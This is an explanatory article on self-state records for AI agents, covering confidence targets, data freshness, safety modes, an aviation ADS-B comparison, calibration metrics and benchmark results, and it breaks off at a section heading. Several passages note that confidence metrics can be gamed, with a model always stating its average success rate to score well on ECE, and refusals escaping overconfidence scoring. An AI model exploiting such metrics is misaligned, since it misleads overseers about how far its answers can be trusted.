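# Self-State Records for AI Systems: Reporting Confidence, Data Freshness and Safety Mode

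## What a self-state record is

A self-state record is a structured message that describes an AI system's current condition in a form software can read. It usually covers how likely the system's answer is to be right, how old the information behind the answer is, and which safety restrictions are in force. The AI system or the software around it may write the record, and often both contribute. The component that issues the record is the emitter, and the person or program that reads it is the receiver. Some writers call the record a self-state object.

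A fluent answer looks the same whether the data behind it is a minute old or a month old. A human reader can ask a follow-up question, but readers are increasingly other programs, which act on what they receive. Several groups published formats for self-state records in 2026, but there is no agreed standard among them. Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026), for example, offer the format in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* as a draft for discussion.

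### Models, prompts and agents

Most of these systems run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. The text it receives is the prompt. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability, called a token probability, for every token that could come next. Surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The model computes these probabilities through many layers of arithmetic. The intermediate numbers are its internal activations, which researchers with access to the model can inspect but ordinary users never see.

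A user can also ask the model how sure it is. The reply, such as "90 per cent", is stated confidence. It is also generated text, and it need not match the token probabilities. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, which reports experiments on self-knowledge in language models, points out that models produce a probability with every token but have no access to those probabilities, though they may have access to some internal signal that correlates with them.

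An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools, so it can query a database or place an order as well as answer questions. Gosmar and colleagues define the term slightly more broadly, as an autonomous software component that uses AI models, memory and tools to pursue goals or act on someone's behalf. Under either definition, much of an agent's condition lies outside the model: whether the database responds, what the agent has permission to do, and which model is running.

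### A record from a hospital pharmacy

Suppose a hospital runs an agent that tells the wards whether a medicine is in stock. At ten past two in the afternoon a nurse asks about amoxicillin 500 mg capsules, and the agent replies that the pharmacy has them. This record comes with the reply:

```json
{
  "answer_id": "stock-4471",
  "confidence": {"value": 0.90, "target": "this_answer", "written_by": "model"},
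  "stock_counted_at": {"value": "2026-12-04T06:00:00Z", "written_by": "stock_database"},
  "safety_mode": {"value": "read_only", "written_by": "agent_host"},
  "answered_by": {"value": "model-b", "written_by": "agent_host"},
  "issued_at": {"value": "2026-12-04T14:10:00Z", "written_by": "agent_host"}
}
```

The `answer_id` ties the record to one reply, so that a program holding twenty replies and twenty records can match them up.

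The `confidence` field holds a number and a target. Here the target is the reply, so 0.90 is the probability that the capsules are in stock. With a different target, the same number could describe how well the agent answers stock questions in general, or how likely it is that an action, such as sending a porter to the pharmacy, is wise. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026), which proposes an architecture for systems of agents, warns that a number alone is ambiguous: 0.87 may reflect calibration (how well past probabilities matched outcomes), a rule of thumb, or a provider's subjective claim. The paper calls for evidence and a named evaluator beside the number.

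`stock_counted_at` gives the time of the last count, eight hours and ten minutes before the reply. The model may have read the database correctly and still be wrong if a ward took the last box at noon. A separate field lets the nurse judge how far to rely on the count, perhaps from knowing how quickly amoxicillin is used. Sharma and Shah's sample record also scores the data and the model separately, giving the data 0.86 based on a freshness check and the model 0.84 based on a calibration profile. Averaging these with six other components gives 0.91, so a receiver that saw only the average would miss both lower scores.

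The `safety_mode` field describes the restrictions, substitutions or reduced permissions currently in force. In `read_only`, the agent can look up stock but cannot reserve or order anything, so a ward's scheduling program can check the field and send its reservation elsewhere. The `answered_by` field names the model that produced the reply. If the hospital normally runs model-a but another model answered, the accuracy figures that staff collected on model-a may not hold for that reply.

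`issued_at` dates the record itself, not the stock count. If the message sits in a queue until evening, the mode may have changed by then.

The `written_by` field shows where each value came from. Only the confidence figure comes from the model. The count time comes from the database, and the rest comes from the agent host, the software that passes prompts to the model and carries out its tool calls. The sources are divided this way because a language model can write a plausible timestamp as easily as a true one. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) makes it a design rule that an agent's description of itself is "not trusted merely because the language model generated it". In Yang's scheme, which nobody has yet built, signed manifests supply identity and permissions, a scheduler supplies the task state, and a registry supplies the list of working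 tools. The model may interpret and summarise these fields but not write them.

*Springdrift* (2026) describes a block of this sort in software for running agents over long periods. On every cycle the software computes the time, the queue, overdue jobs and a rolling summary of recent performance, without consulting a model, and inserts the result into the prompt of the agent, which is the receiver here. Even without a model, the fields were not right at first. An earlier version counted successes only since the last restart, and the small samples made the figures noisy, so the developers switched to counts from the stored history.

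A self-report is a system's statement about itself, such as the model's 0.90. An outside observation comes from another component that watches the system, as when a monitor on the ordering system records that the agent has placed no orders all day. An attestation is a statement that its issuer has signed with a cryptographic key, so that a receiver can verify who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. A signed statement can still be false, because a host with a wrong configuration can sign a wrong mode. Whether a statement is a self-report also depends on what one counts as part of the system. The host's entry for safety mode is an outside observation of the model, but for the nurse, the whole record is the pharmacy system's report about itself.

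### Logs, model cards and explanations

A log records what happened. The pharmacy's log would show a database query at 14:09, the rows returned and the reply sent. Gosmar and colleagues distinguish a log from a self-state record by timing, because tracing tools export an entry once an operation completes and so have no model of the agent's condition between operations. Keeping every self-state record in order produces a log of states, but the nurse needs the current record.

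A model card is a fixed document about a model, and a system card is one about a whole system. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey, proposes that a system card list the model, tools, memory, guardrails and level of autonomy, and that summaries of the system's activity be provided as separate audit evidence. The card for the pharmacy agent might state that the agent can run in read-only mode, but a card written in the spring can't show whether the agent is in that mode at ten past two.

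An explanation gives the reason for an answer, such as "the database shows forty boxes". It can be accurate even when the system's state is poor, for example if the count dates from six in the morning, and a system in perfect order can still give a bad explanation. *Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) also separates these matters, saying that operators should be able to see how an agent works, what it is doing and why it acts as it does. It adds that a finished task should leave a record of the entire operation.

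Labels for AI-generated content come closest to a self-state record. *A Prompt-Aware Structuring Framework for Reliable Reuse of AI-Generated Content* (2026) bases its label on nine questions, including which model produced the content, when and with what confidence, who modified it, and what its digital signature is. The label overlaps heavily with the pharmacy record, but it is permanently attached to the content. None of the nine questions covers how old the underlying information was or which restrictions were active.

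### The precedent in aviation

Aircraft have broadcast records of this kind for years. In Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B), equipment on board works out the aircraft's position, typically from navigation satellites, and transmits it to air traffic controllers and suitably equipped aircraft nearby. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required ADS-B in designated airspace since January 2020, according to its *Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast Operations* (2025). The system is called "dependent" because it relies on the aircraft's own equipment to supply the position, whereas radar measures the aircraft from outside.

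A receiver that has only the broadcast cannot check that position, so the aircraft also transmits codes that indicate how good the position data is. *§ 91.227 Automatic Dependent Surveillance-Broadcast (ADS-B) Out equipment performance requirements*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), sets the minimum values. The FAA's *Airworthiness Approval of Automatic Dependent Surveillance* (2015) lists the matching code numbers.

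| Code | What it describes | US minimum |
|---|---|---|
| NACp, navigation accuracy category for position | Distance within which the reported position is correct, with 95% probability | Under 0.05 nautical miles, or 92.6 m (code 8) |
| NACv, navigation accuracy category for velocity | Error in the reported velocity | Under 10 m per second (code 1) |
| NIC, navigation integrity category | Radius of a containment circle around the reported position | Under 0.2 nautical miles, or 370.4 m (code 7) |
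| SIL, source integrity level | Probability that the true position lies outside that circle without an alert, assuming no equipment fault | At most 1 in 10 million per flight hour or per sample (code 3) |
| SDA, system design assurance | Probability that an equipment fault sends out false or misleading information | At most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour (code 2) |

Accuracy and integrity measure different things. At the minimum accuracy, as many as one position report in twenty may be off by more than 92.6 metres, which is tolerable for displaying an aircraft on a screen but a weak basis for keeping aircraft apart. The integrity circle is four times as wide, and the chance that the aircraft is outside it without warning is tiny.

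The receiver can use the circle to calculate the least distance between two aircraft. If they report positions three nautical miles apart, each with a bound of 0.2 miles, they were at least 2.6 miles apart at the moment of measurement, barring the rare failures that SIL and SDA describe. The controller's software can calculate this without any information about satellites. If one aircraft's bound then widens to 2 miles, the separation the controller can count on shrinks to 0.8 miles, even though the reported positions are the same. Without any bounds, the software could not calculate a minimum distance from the reported positions.

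The bound also lets each receiver set its own standard. According to the FAA, aircraft transmit the NIC so that controllers and other aircraft can determine whether the position is good enough for their intended use. The FAA's *Automatic Dependent Surveillance—Broadcast (ADS–B) Out Performance Requirements* (2010) shows how much those uses differ. The agency first proposed an accuracy of 30 metres for everyone, but dropped that stricter requirement after concluding that controllers needed only 0.05 nautical miles and that just two applications, both for spotting traffic on and around runways, needed the finer figure. Similarly, the pharmacy's eight-hour-old count is good enough for planning next week's order, but not for a patient who needs the drug now.

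In the same rule-making, the FAA had to deal with a single code, SIL, that under the earlier technical standard covered both the chance of leaving the containment circle and the chance of a fault that transmits false data. The agency's modelling showed a need for 1 in 10 million on the first and 1 in 100,000 on the second, which one code could not express. The FAA had at first proposed to accept 1 in 100,000 for both. A revised standard then split the code into SIL and SDA, so the FAA could set each limit separately in the final rule.

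The eCFR text also sets time limits. Equipment must transmit a position within 2.0 seconds of measuring it, and an airborne aircraft must transmit at least once per second. Changes in most of the quality codes must go out within 10 seconds, and changes in the NIC within 12. The FAA allowed the extra two seconds because manufacturers objected that satellite receivers could take the full 10 seconds to detect a fault. It first checked that the longer delay would not affect existing separation standards. When the equipment detects an integrity fault, it sets NIC and NACp to zero, and a NIC of zero means "unknown". Anyone receiving the broadcasts can estimate from these limits roughly how long a good code could continue after a detectable fault.

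All of this is self-reported, and the FAA did not plan to rely on it alone. Its 2015 guidance describes independent checks by radar and other ranging methods that would mark each position valid, invalid or unknown. The checks' usual tolerance was 0.56 nautical miles around airports and 1.9 en route, much looser than the 0.2 that aircraft must declare, so they would catch only large errors.

An outside check is useful because interference with satellite signals can make an aircraft's reported position wrong while its declared bound stays good. The quality codes often do respond to interference, and *Wide-Area GNSS Interference Monitoring with CYGNSS GNSS-R Delay-Doppler Noise Floor Observations* (2026) treats a NIC of 6 or below from several aircraft at once as a sign of interference in the area. But *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks* (2026),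 which looked for abrupt jumps in reported tracks, found that more than 99% of the confirmed anomalies during an announced period of interference still carried high quality codes. That percentage covers only the anomalies the track check picked out, not all broadcasts, so it gives no overall error rate for the codes.

The aircraft's codes have published definitions, approved equipment and a legal minimum behind them. The pharmacy agent's 0.90 has none of these, so it is unclear what each field in the agent's record means, whether it is true, and what a reader should do with it. These questions need to be answered in that order, because nobody can test a field that has no fixed meaning, and a nurse deciding whether to send for the capsules needs some idea of how often a 0.90 is wrong.

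## What a confidence figure claims

The pharmacy agent's record listed a target beside its confidence figure of 0.90, because the figure could otherwise have referred to one reply, a general ability or whether an action is suitable. A system can have good grounds for a different number for each of these, so "confidence 0.8" is incomplete without a target.

### An answer, an ability or an action

Language models generate text partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates two targets. Response confidence is the probability that one particular answer is correct. Capability confidence is the share of answers that would be correct if the model answered the same question repeatedly. If a model gets a dosage calculation right on eight runs out of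 ten, its capability confidence for that question is 0.8. A perfect checker would still give each answer a response confidence of 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong.

The paper proves how far apart the two targets lie. If a tester scores figures by their squared distance from the target, then on average:

error against single answers = error against capability + variance of correctness

For the dosage question, the variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. A model that states 0.8 reports its capability exactly, yet its average squared error against single answers is 0.16. A tester who wants to check how accurately the model reports its capability, but scores it against single answers, would therefore penalize a correct report.

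The difference matters to anyone deciding how many attempts to pay for. On a set of maths problems, Yang and colleagues predicted the chance that a batch of 64 attempts would contain at least one correct answer. For Qwen3-8B, a small open model, predictions based on knowing for certain whether one sampled answer was right had a mean squared error of 0.154. The error was 0.013 for predictions based on a rough estimate of capability, which a simple classifier read from the model's internal activations.

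Being able to answer one question is also narrower than being able to do a kind of task. The pharmacy agent might answer 95% of stock questions correctly and still do badly on those about controlled drugs, so a record that reports an ability has to state which tasks it covers.

The result of an action depends on how the world responds. Before an agent carries out a proposed step, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, estimate the probability that it will advance the task. Their example is a computer command that is valid and relevant but fails because a file or permission is missing. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, argues against scoring single steps in long tasks. Many routes can reach the same goal, so several actions may be right at one moment, and "the correct step" has no clear meaning. Hathidara instead aims to estimate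 the probability that the whole attempt will succeed, given everything that has happened so far.

Each target seems to suit a different decision. A figure for the next step helps a supervisor block one bad command, and a figure for the whole attempt helps in deciding whether to continue. Neither figure accounts for the consequences of a mistake, which must be considered when judging whether an action is "suitable". A one-in-ten chance of finding the capsules on another ward may justify a phone call, but a nine-in-ten chance that a file is a duplicate may not justify deleting it.

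### Before and after the attempt

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) distinguishes in-advance confidence, which a model states before it tries a task, from after-the-fact confidence, which it states once it has an answer. In one experiment, a model is offered coding tasks that earn it a dollar if it succeeds and cost it a dollar if it fails. The model must decide before it starts, so only in-advance confidence can help it turn down a bad offer. After-the-fact confidence can still help someone decide whether to check the work before using it.

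A definition from Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, covers both:

P(the agent succeeds at the task | I)

Here I is the information available at the moment of asking. Before a coding task, it consists of a description of the problem and a read-only view of the code. Partway through, it also includes the steps so far, and at the end it includes the patch, the proposed change to the code. The probability depends on I, so it can change while the task and the model stay the same. In one reported case, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before the attempt because the fix depended on an exact name that it would have to supply without a reference. After reading a finished patch, the same model estimated 82%. The patch looked plausible but failed, so the additional information made the estimate worse.

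An "in advance" label can also be wrong. Reasoning models work through a problem in hidden text before they reply, so they could solve a short task before they produce an estimate of their success. Barkan and colleagues set the allowance for hidden reasoning to zero in their single-step tests to prevent this. A record therefore needs to include both the figure's target and the stage at which the system produced the figure.

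### Measuring the figures

Once the target and the stage are fixed, a tester can compare the confidence figures with the actual outcomes. For each task i of N, let cᵢ be the system's confidence, and let yᵢ be 1 if it succeeded and 0 if it failed.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and results. Of all the tasks on which a calibrated system states 0.8, it gets 80% right. This is a property of many figures together, and a single failure at 0.8 shows nothing. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the tasks into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by its share of the tasks:

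ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b.

Discrimination is how well confidence separates successes from failures. Its usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which has a simple meaning. Pick one success and one failure at random. AUROC is the probability that the success has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

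AUROC = (pairs where the success ranks higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all success–failure pairs

A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. How ties are scored matters when a system uses only a few round numbers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses a formula that gives ties no credit, so a system that always states the same figure would score 0.

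The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Now take three agents that each attempt the same 100 tasks and solve the same 70.

| Agent | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 on all 100 tasks (70 right) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 0.9 on 60 tasks (54 right), 0.4 on 40 tasks (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
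| C | 0.95 on B's 60 tasks, 0.75 on B's 40 tasks | 0.17 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

For B, the squared gaps are 54 × 0.01 for the successes at 0.9, 6 × 0.81 for the failures at 0.9, 16 × 0.36 for the successes at 0.4 and 24 × 0.16 for the failures at 0.4. They add up to 15, and dividing by 100 gives 0.15. For the AUROC, 70 successes and 30 failures make 2,100 pairs. The success ranks higher in 1,296 pairs and ties in 708. Counting each tie as half gives (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

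A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B's figures help anyone choose which tasks to check. A could be B at an earlier stage. An agent that knows only that it succeeds on 70% of tasks should state 0.7 for each one. After seeing its own work, it may be able to sort the tasks into 0.9s and 0.4s. These later figures still average 0.7, as they should if both sets are calibrated.

A standard split of the Brier score shows where each agent gains and loses:

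Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability

Uncertainty depends only on the tasks, so it is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for all three agents. Resolution measures how much the success rates in an agent's groups differ from the overall rate, and larger is better. It is 0 for A, and 0.06 for B and C. Reliability is the calibration error in squared form, so smaller is better, despite the name. It is 0 for A and B, and about 0.05 for C.

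*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that the uncertainty term equals the score a forecaster would get by always stating the overall success rate, so a useful forecaster has to beat it. C narrowly beats it because its resolution is slightly larger than its calibration error. C therefore scores slightly better than A, even though C is badly overconfident and A is perfectly calibrated.

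C is also easy to repair. Anyone with a record of its past results can replace each 0.95 with 0.9 and each 0.75 with 0.4, which turns C into B. This does not change the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the figures. Relabelling cannot repair A in this way, because any rule would replace its 0.7 with the same new number on every task. Repairing A requires information that distinguishes one task from another.

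Kaddour and colleagues found a real example of C. They asked GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding model, to look for bugs in a patch before estimating whether it worked. Its confidence fell by almost the same amount on good patches (0.11) as on bad ones (0.12). The calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30, but fitting a correction curve to the original confidence figures reduced it to 0.01. Such a correction keeps the figures in the same order, so their AUROC stayed at only 0.58, and the corrected model was calibrated but not much more informative than A.

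AUROC can also show whether a confidence figure tracks what its label says it measures. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Kumaran had models answer a question and rate their confidence, then decide separately whether to give a user that answer or reply "I don't know". When the models rated their confidence on a scale of worded levels, AUROC was 0.05 to 0.26 higher for predicting this decision than for predicting correctness, across eight combinations of model and question set. A field labelled "probability correct" may therefore hold something closer to the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

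### Why honest figures score best

A proper scoring rule is one under which a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability it believes. The Brier score is proper. If the true chance of success is p and the system states c, the expected score is:

p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = p(1 − p) + (c − p)²

The system can't change the first term on the right, and the second is smallest when c equals p. At a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, stating 0.9 gives 0.25, and claiming certainty gives 0.30. According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), Brier remarked that nobody could "game" the score.

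Squaring the difference between confidence and outcome matters because training a model on the absolute difference would reward it for exaggerating. If the model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected error on that measure is 0.42 when it reports 0.7 but 0.30 when it reports certainty.

Expected calibration error (ECE) is not proper either. In *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025) imagine many cases whose true probabilities all differ and lie between one third and two thirds. A forecaster who states each probability exactly never repeats a figure, so without bins each figure is compared with a single outcome of 0 or 1, and the error is at least one third. The error is near zero for a forecaster who states 0.5 every time. Bins reduce the problem, but replacing all the figures with their average still never raises the error. A developer who optimised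 for ECE alone could therefore end up with agent A.

ECE also depends on how the bins are chosen. Suppose an agent states 0.6 on B's 60 easier tasks and 0.9 on the 40 harder ones, which is the wrong way round. With ten equal bins, its ECE is 0.38. With two bins split at 0.5, both confidence levels fall in the same bin, so the errors mostly cancel and the ECE drops to 0.02. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the Brier score as its main measure partly because it needs no bins.

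The Brier score has a weakness too, since it mixes calibration with task difficulty. A scores 0.21 with no calibration error, but the same strategy would score 0.0475 on tasks with a 95% success rate. Comparing Brier scores from different sets of tasks can therefore mislead, and a tester who wants to know what to fix needs to measure calibration and discrimination separately.

### Whether one number is enough

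These measures compare a confidence figure with results, but they don't show why the figure is low. In *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) try to separate the reasons with a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, which divides a system's self-assessment into five factors. Their running example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. Roadside sensors give uncertain information about the gang, and a human supervisor decides whether the truck should go.

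| Factor | Question | What would lower it for the truck |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results acceptable? | A tighter deadline or an extra stop far from the destination |
| Solver quality | Is the planning method good enough for this task? | Fewer simulated journeys behind each decision |
| Model quality | Does the system's model fit the real world? | A coarser representation of time and place |
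| Alignment quality | Did the system understand what the user wants? | Doubt about how to translate the supervisor's instructions |
| Past experience | How have similar tasks gone? | Bad results on the same roads, or no earlier attempts |

The paper works out how to calculate only two of the five. For outcome assessment, the truck's software simulates many journeys and compares the results with a standard that a person has set. For solver quality, it compares the truck's planner with a slower, trusted one. On a network of 13 junctions, planners that looked six to ten moves ahead performed about as well as the trusted planner. On a network of 45 junctions, the trusted planner looked 25 moves ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 moves ahead came close. A confidence figure from the small network would have been a poor guide to the large one.

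Confidence factors are worth reporting separately because they call for different remedies. More computing time may help a weak planner, but it won't help if the truck has misinterpreted its instructions, and if the road network is difficult, the only remedy may be not to make the trip. A single combined number hides which factors are low, much as the average of 0.91 in Sharma and Shah's sample record hid two lower scores.

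A supervisor still has to decide whether to send the truck, and the probability of an acceptable delivery is more useful for that decision than five scores. The factor scores are not probabilities. Outcome assessment runs from −1 to 1 and solver quality from 0 to 2, so nobody can check them against outcomes with a Brier score as they stand. The framework also assumes an agent that plans with an explicit model of states, actions and rewards. A language model has no separate planner to inspect, so the five questions are easier to apply to it than the calculations.

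It is probably better for a record to give one probability with a named target, which a tester can score, and to list beside it any factors the system can support with evidence. The factors then explain a low probability without replacing it.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the nurse asks, "Is there any amoxicillin?", and the pharmacy stocks both capsules and a liquid. The agent puts the chance that the nurse means capsules at 0.7 and the chance that capsules are in stock at 0.9, and it replies that capsules are in stock. Its confidence that the reply is true should be 0.9, but its confidence that the reply answers what the nurse meant may be only 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, since a nurse who wanted the liquid has learned nothing useful. The agent could honestly report either figure. In the terms of Israelsen and colleagues, alignment quality is the weak factor, and the agent can raise it by asking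 which form the nurse wants.

When a question has several right answers, the probability a model gives its chosen words can understate its chance of being right. Asked to name one antibiotic in stock, a model might spread its probability evenly over five drugs, all of them on the shelf. Each name then has a probability of 0.2, but the model is certain to be right. Yang and colleagues' definition of capability avoids this problem because it counts every correct answer as a success. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite MAQA, a set of questions with several valid answers, as evidence that uncertainty estimates can get worse on such questions. If the nurse instead asks for all the antibiotics and the agent lists four of the five, whether the reply is right depends on whether the target is a complete list or a list without false entries, so the record has to specify which.

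On a long task, the meaning of a confidence figure depends on what counts as success and when the agent stated the figure. If an agent has placed six of twelve orders, a confidence of 0.8 could mean that the six are correct, that the next order will go through, or that all twelve will be in place by the end. *Last Step Matters* (2026) shows that a midway figure can be badly misleading. Halfway through long tasks, agents' mean confidence was 77%, but they went on to succeed in 31% of cases.

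Good discrimination on long tasks can also be misleading. Hathidara gives three reasons a step in a successful attempt may get a higher figure than a step in a failed one: the task was easy, the attempt was going well, or the end was near. Only the second shows that the agent can judge its own progress. In two of Hathidara's three test environments, a score based only on the step number and the length of the output did at least as well as confidence figures the agent had learned through training. A fairer test compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, at the same step.

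Neither comparison determines whether placing ten orders out of twelve counts as a success. Israelsen and colleagues have the evaluator set that standard in advance, for example as an acceptable share of damaged doughnuts. For the pharmacy, the standard might be "at least ten orders placed by five o'clock, with no wrong drug". At any stage, the agent can give a probability of meeting it, and at five o'clock the pharmacist can check whether it was met.

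## How accurate models' stated confidence is

Researchers test stated confidence by comparing hundreds or thousands of confidence figures with the outcomes, because a single afternoon's orders are too few to show whether an agent's 0.8 was accurate.

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) traces research on models' stated confidence to 2022. That year, Kadavath and colleagues found that language models could sometimes evaluate their own answers, and Lin and colleagues taught models to express calibrated uncertainty in words. In 2023, Tian and colleagues found that asking a chat model for its confidence could work better than reading its token probabilities. ffrench-Constant and colleagues summarise research by Xiong and colleagues in which stated confidence usually exceeded accuracy but improved as models became more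 capable. They also describe a 2024 benchmark by Yang, Tsai and Yamada in which the wording of the prompt made a substantial difference. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in these studies.

### Multiple-choice questions

ConfidenceBench, which ffrench-Constant and colleagues released in July 2026, tests 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 200 multiple-choice questions. The first author wrote every question without help from a language model and keeps the questions private so that models can't learn them in training. Fifty test spatial reasoning, such as where a marble ends up after someone puts it in a mug with a hole in the bottom and turns the mug upside down. Fifty are multi-step calculations, and fifty ask for exact words from well-known books. The other fifty are "unknowable" questions, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular street corner in Madrid on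 1 April 2026.

The prompt instructs the model to choose one of four options and give its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. It defines 100 as certainty, 50 as a coin flip and 25 as a random guess. Each model answered the full set of questions three times.

Someone who guesses at random and states 25% every time can expect a Brier score of 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. That comparison makes some of them look worse than they are, because a random guesser's low success rate keeps its squared errors small. A better comparison is with the constant forecast described earlier, in which a model always states its own success rate. The last column below gives the score each model would get that way, calculated from its accuracy.

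| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
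| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |
| One human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |

Claude Opus 4.1 scored slightly worse than the random guesser, but its confidence figures still did better than stating the same figure every time, so they carried some information. Gemini 2.5 Pro's figures did no better than a constant one. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest models in the test, would have scored far better by stating 55% every time. Nearly all its figures were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was overconfident on every kind of question except the unknowable ones.

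The paper's main finding is that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. The Brier scores at the top of the table are thin evidence for this, because Claude Opus 4.6 leads Gemini only before rounding. The difference is clearer in a version of calibration error that smooths over the bins, which is 0.059 for Opus and 0.115 for Gemini. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro is more convincing. They answered almost the same share of questions correctly, but their Brier scores were 0.145 and 0.213.

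Larger models scored better than smaller ones of the same generation in every family. More reasoning helped up to a point. GPT-5 scored 0.141 with low reasoning effort, 0.117 with standard and 0.121 with high (lower is better), but the difference between the last two is within the normal variation between runs.

The human baseline is weak evidence about people in general because it comes from one volunteer, who had internet access and exactly one minute per question. The paper also reports this volunteer's accuracy inconsistently. It gives 88%, 92%, 56% and 28% for the four kinds of question, which average 66%, but 70.5% overall.

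On the unknowable questions, the stronger models mostly stated 25% confidence, as they should for a blind guess among four options, but they were right far more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues call this underconfidence. But if the models had no way of knowing the answers, none could have beaten chance by much. Perhaps one option tended to look more plausible than the other three, or the models knew some of the facts. The volunteer answered 28% correctly, little better than chance. Because the questions are private, outsiders cannot find out what helped the models.

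Refusals complicate the ranking further. OpenAI's models and the Gemini 2.5 models refused many of the word-lookup questions, mostly on copyright grounds, and GPT-5 Nano gave no usable answer to 18.7% of all questions. The scoring rule treats a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, which is perfectly calibrated, so a model that refuses a hard question can't be scored as overconfident on it.

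### Easy questions and hard ones

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic problems from the US law school admission test and when judging whether a given answer was made up. On science trivia and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident.

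These sets differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the researchers built one, LifeEval, in which only the difficulty changes. The model is given a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and guesses the age at death. It then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The test is unusually precise because the researchers can compare each stated probability with a known probability instead of a single outcome of 0 or 1.

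For the 1-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the true chance of success was 9.6%. For the 20-year margin, stated confidence averaged 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Between the two margins, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long observed the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. Part of the effect is statistical. If confidence is only a noisy measure of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does.

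The averages hide a large gap between models that reason at length before answering and ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues measured how fast overconfidence grows as questions get harder. A slope of 0 means that confidence falls in step with rising difficulty, and a slope near 1 means that it hardly changes.

| Model | Stated confidence | Actual probability | ECE | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
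| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.025 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.031 | 0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (reasoning) | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.063 | 0.33 |
| GPT-4o (chat) | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.085 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat) | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.185 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku 3 (chat) | 79.8% | 53.0% | 0.267 | 1.00 |

All six models guessed about equally well, so the differences in the table come almost entirely from how they rated their own guesses. Claude Haiku 3 stated roughly the same confidence whether its guess had to be within one year or twenty. The average correlation between stated confidence and the true probability was 0.94 for the five reasoning models and 0.48 for the six chat models. The chat models rounded 91% of their figures to a multiple of five, and the reasoning models rounded 61%.

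LifeEval is a narrow task, and the models may have seen the life tables in training. On the other sets, the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form, which cut the law school problems from 230 to 86. Even so, the hard-easy effect means that a model's average overconfidence depends on how hard the test is. A test that mixes easy and hard questions can make a model look well calibrated when it is underconfident on the easy ones and overconfident on the hard ones.

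### Small models that are nearly always sure

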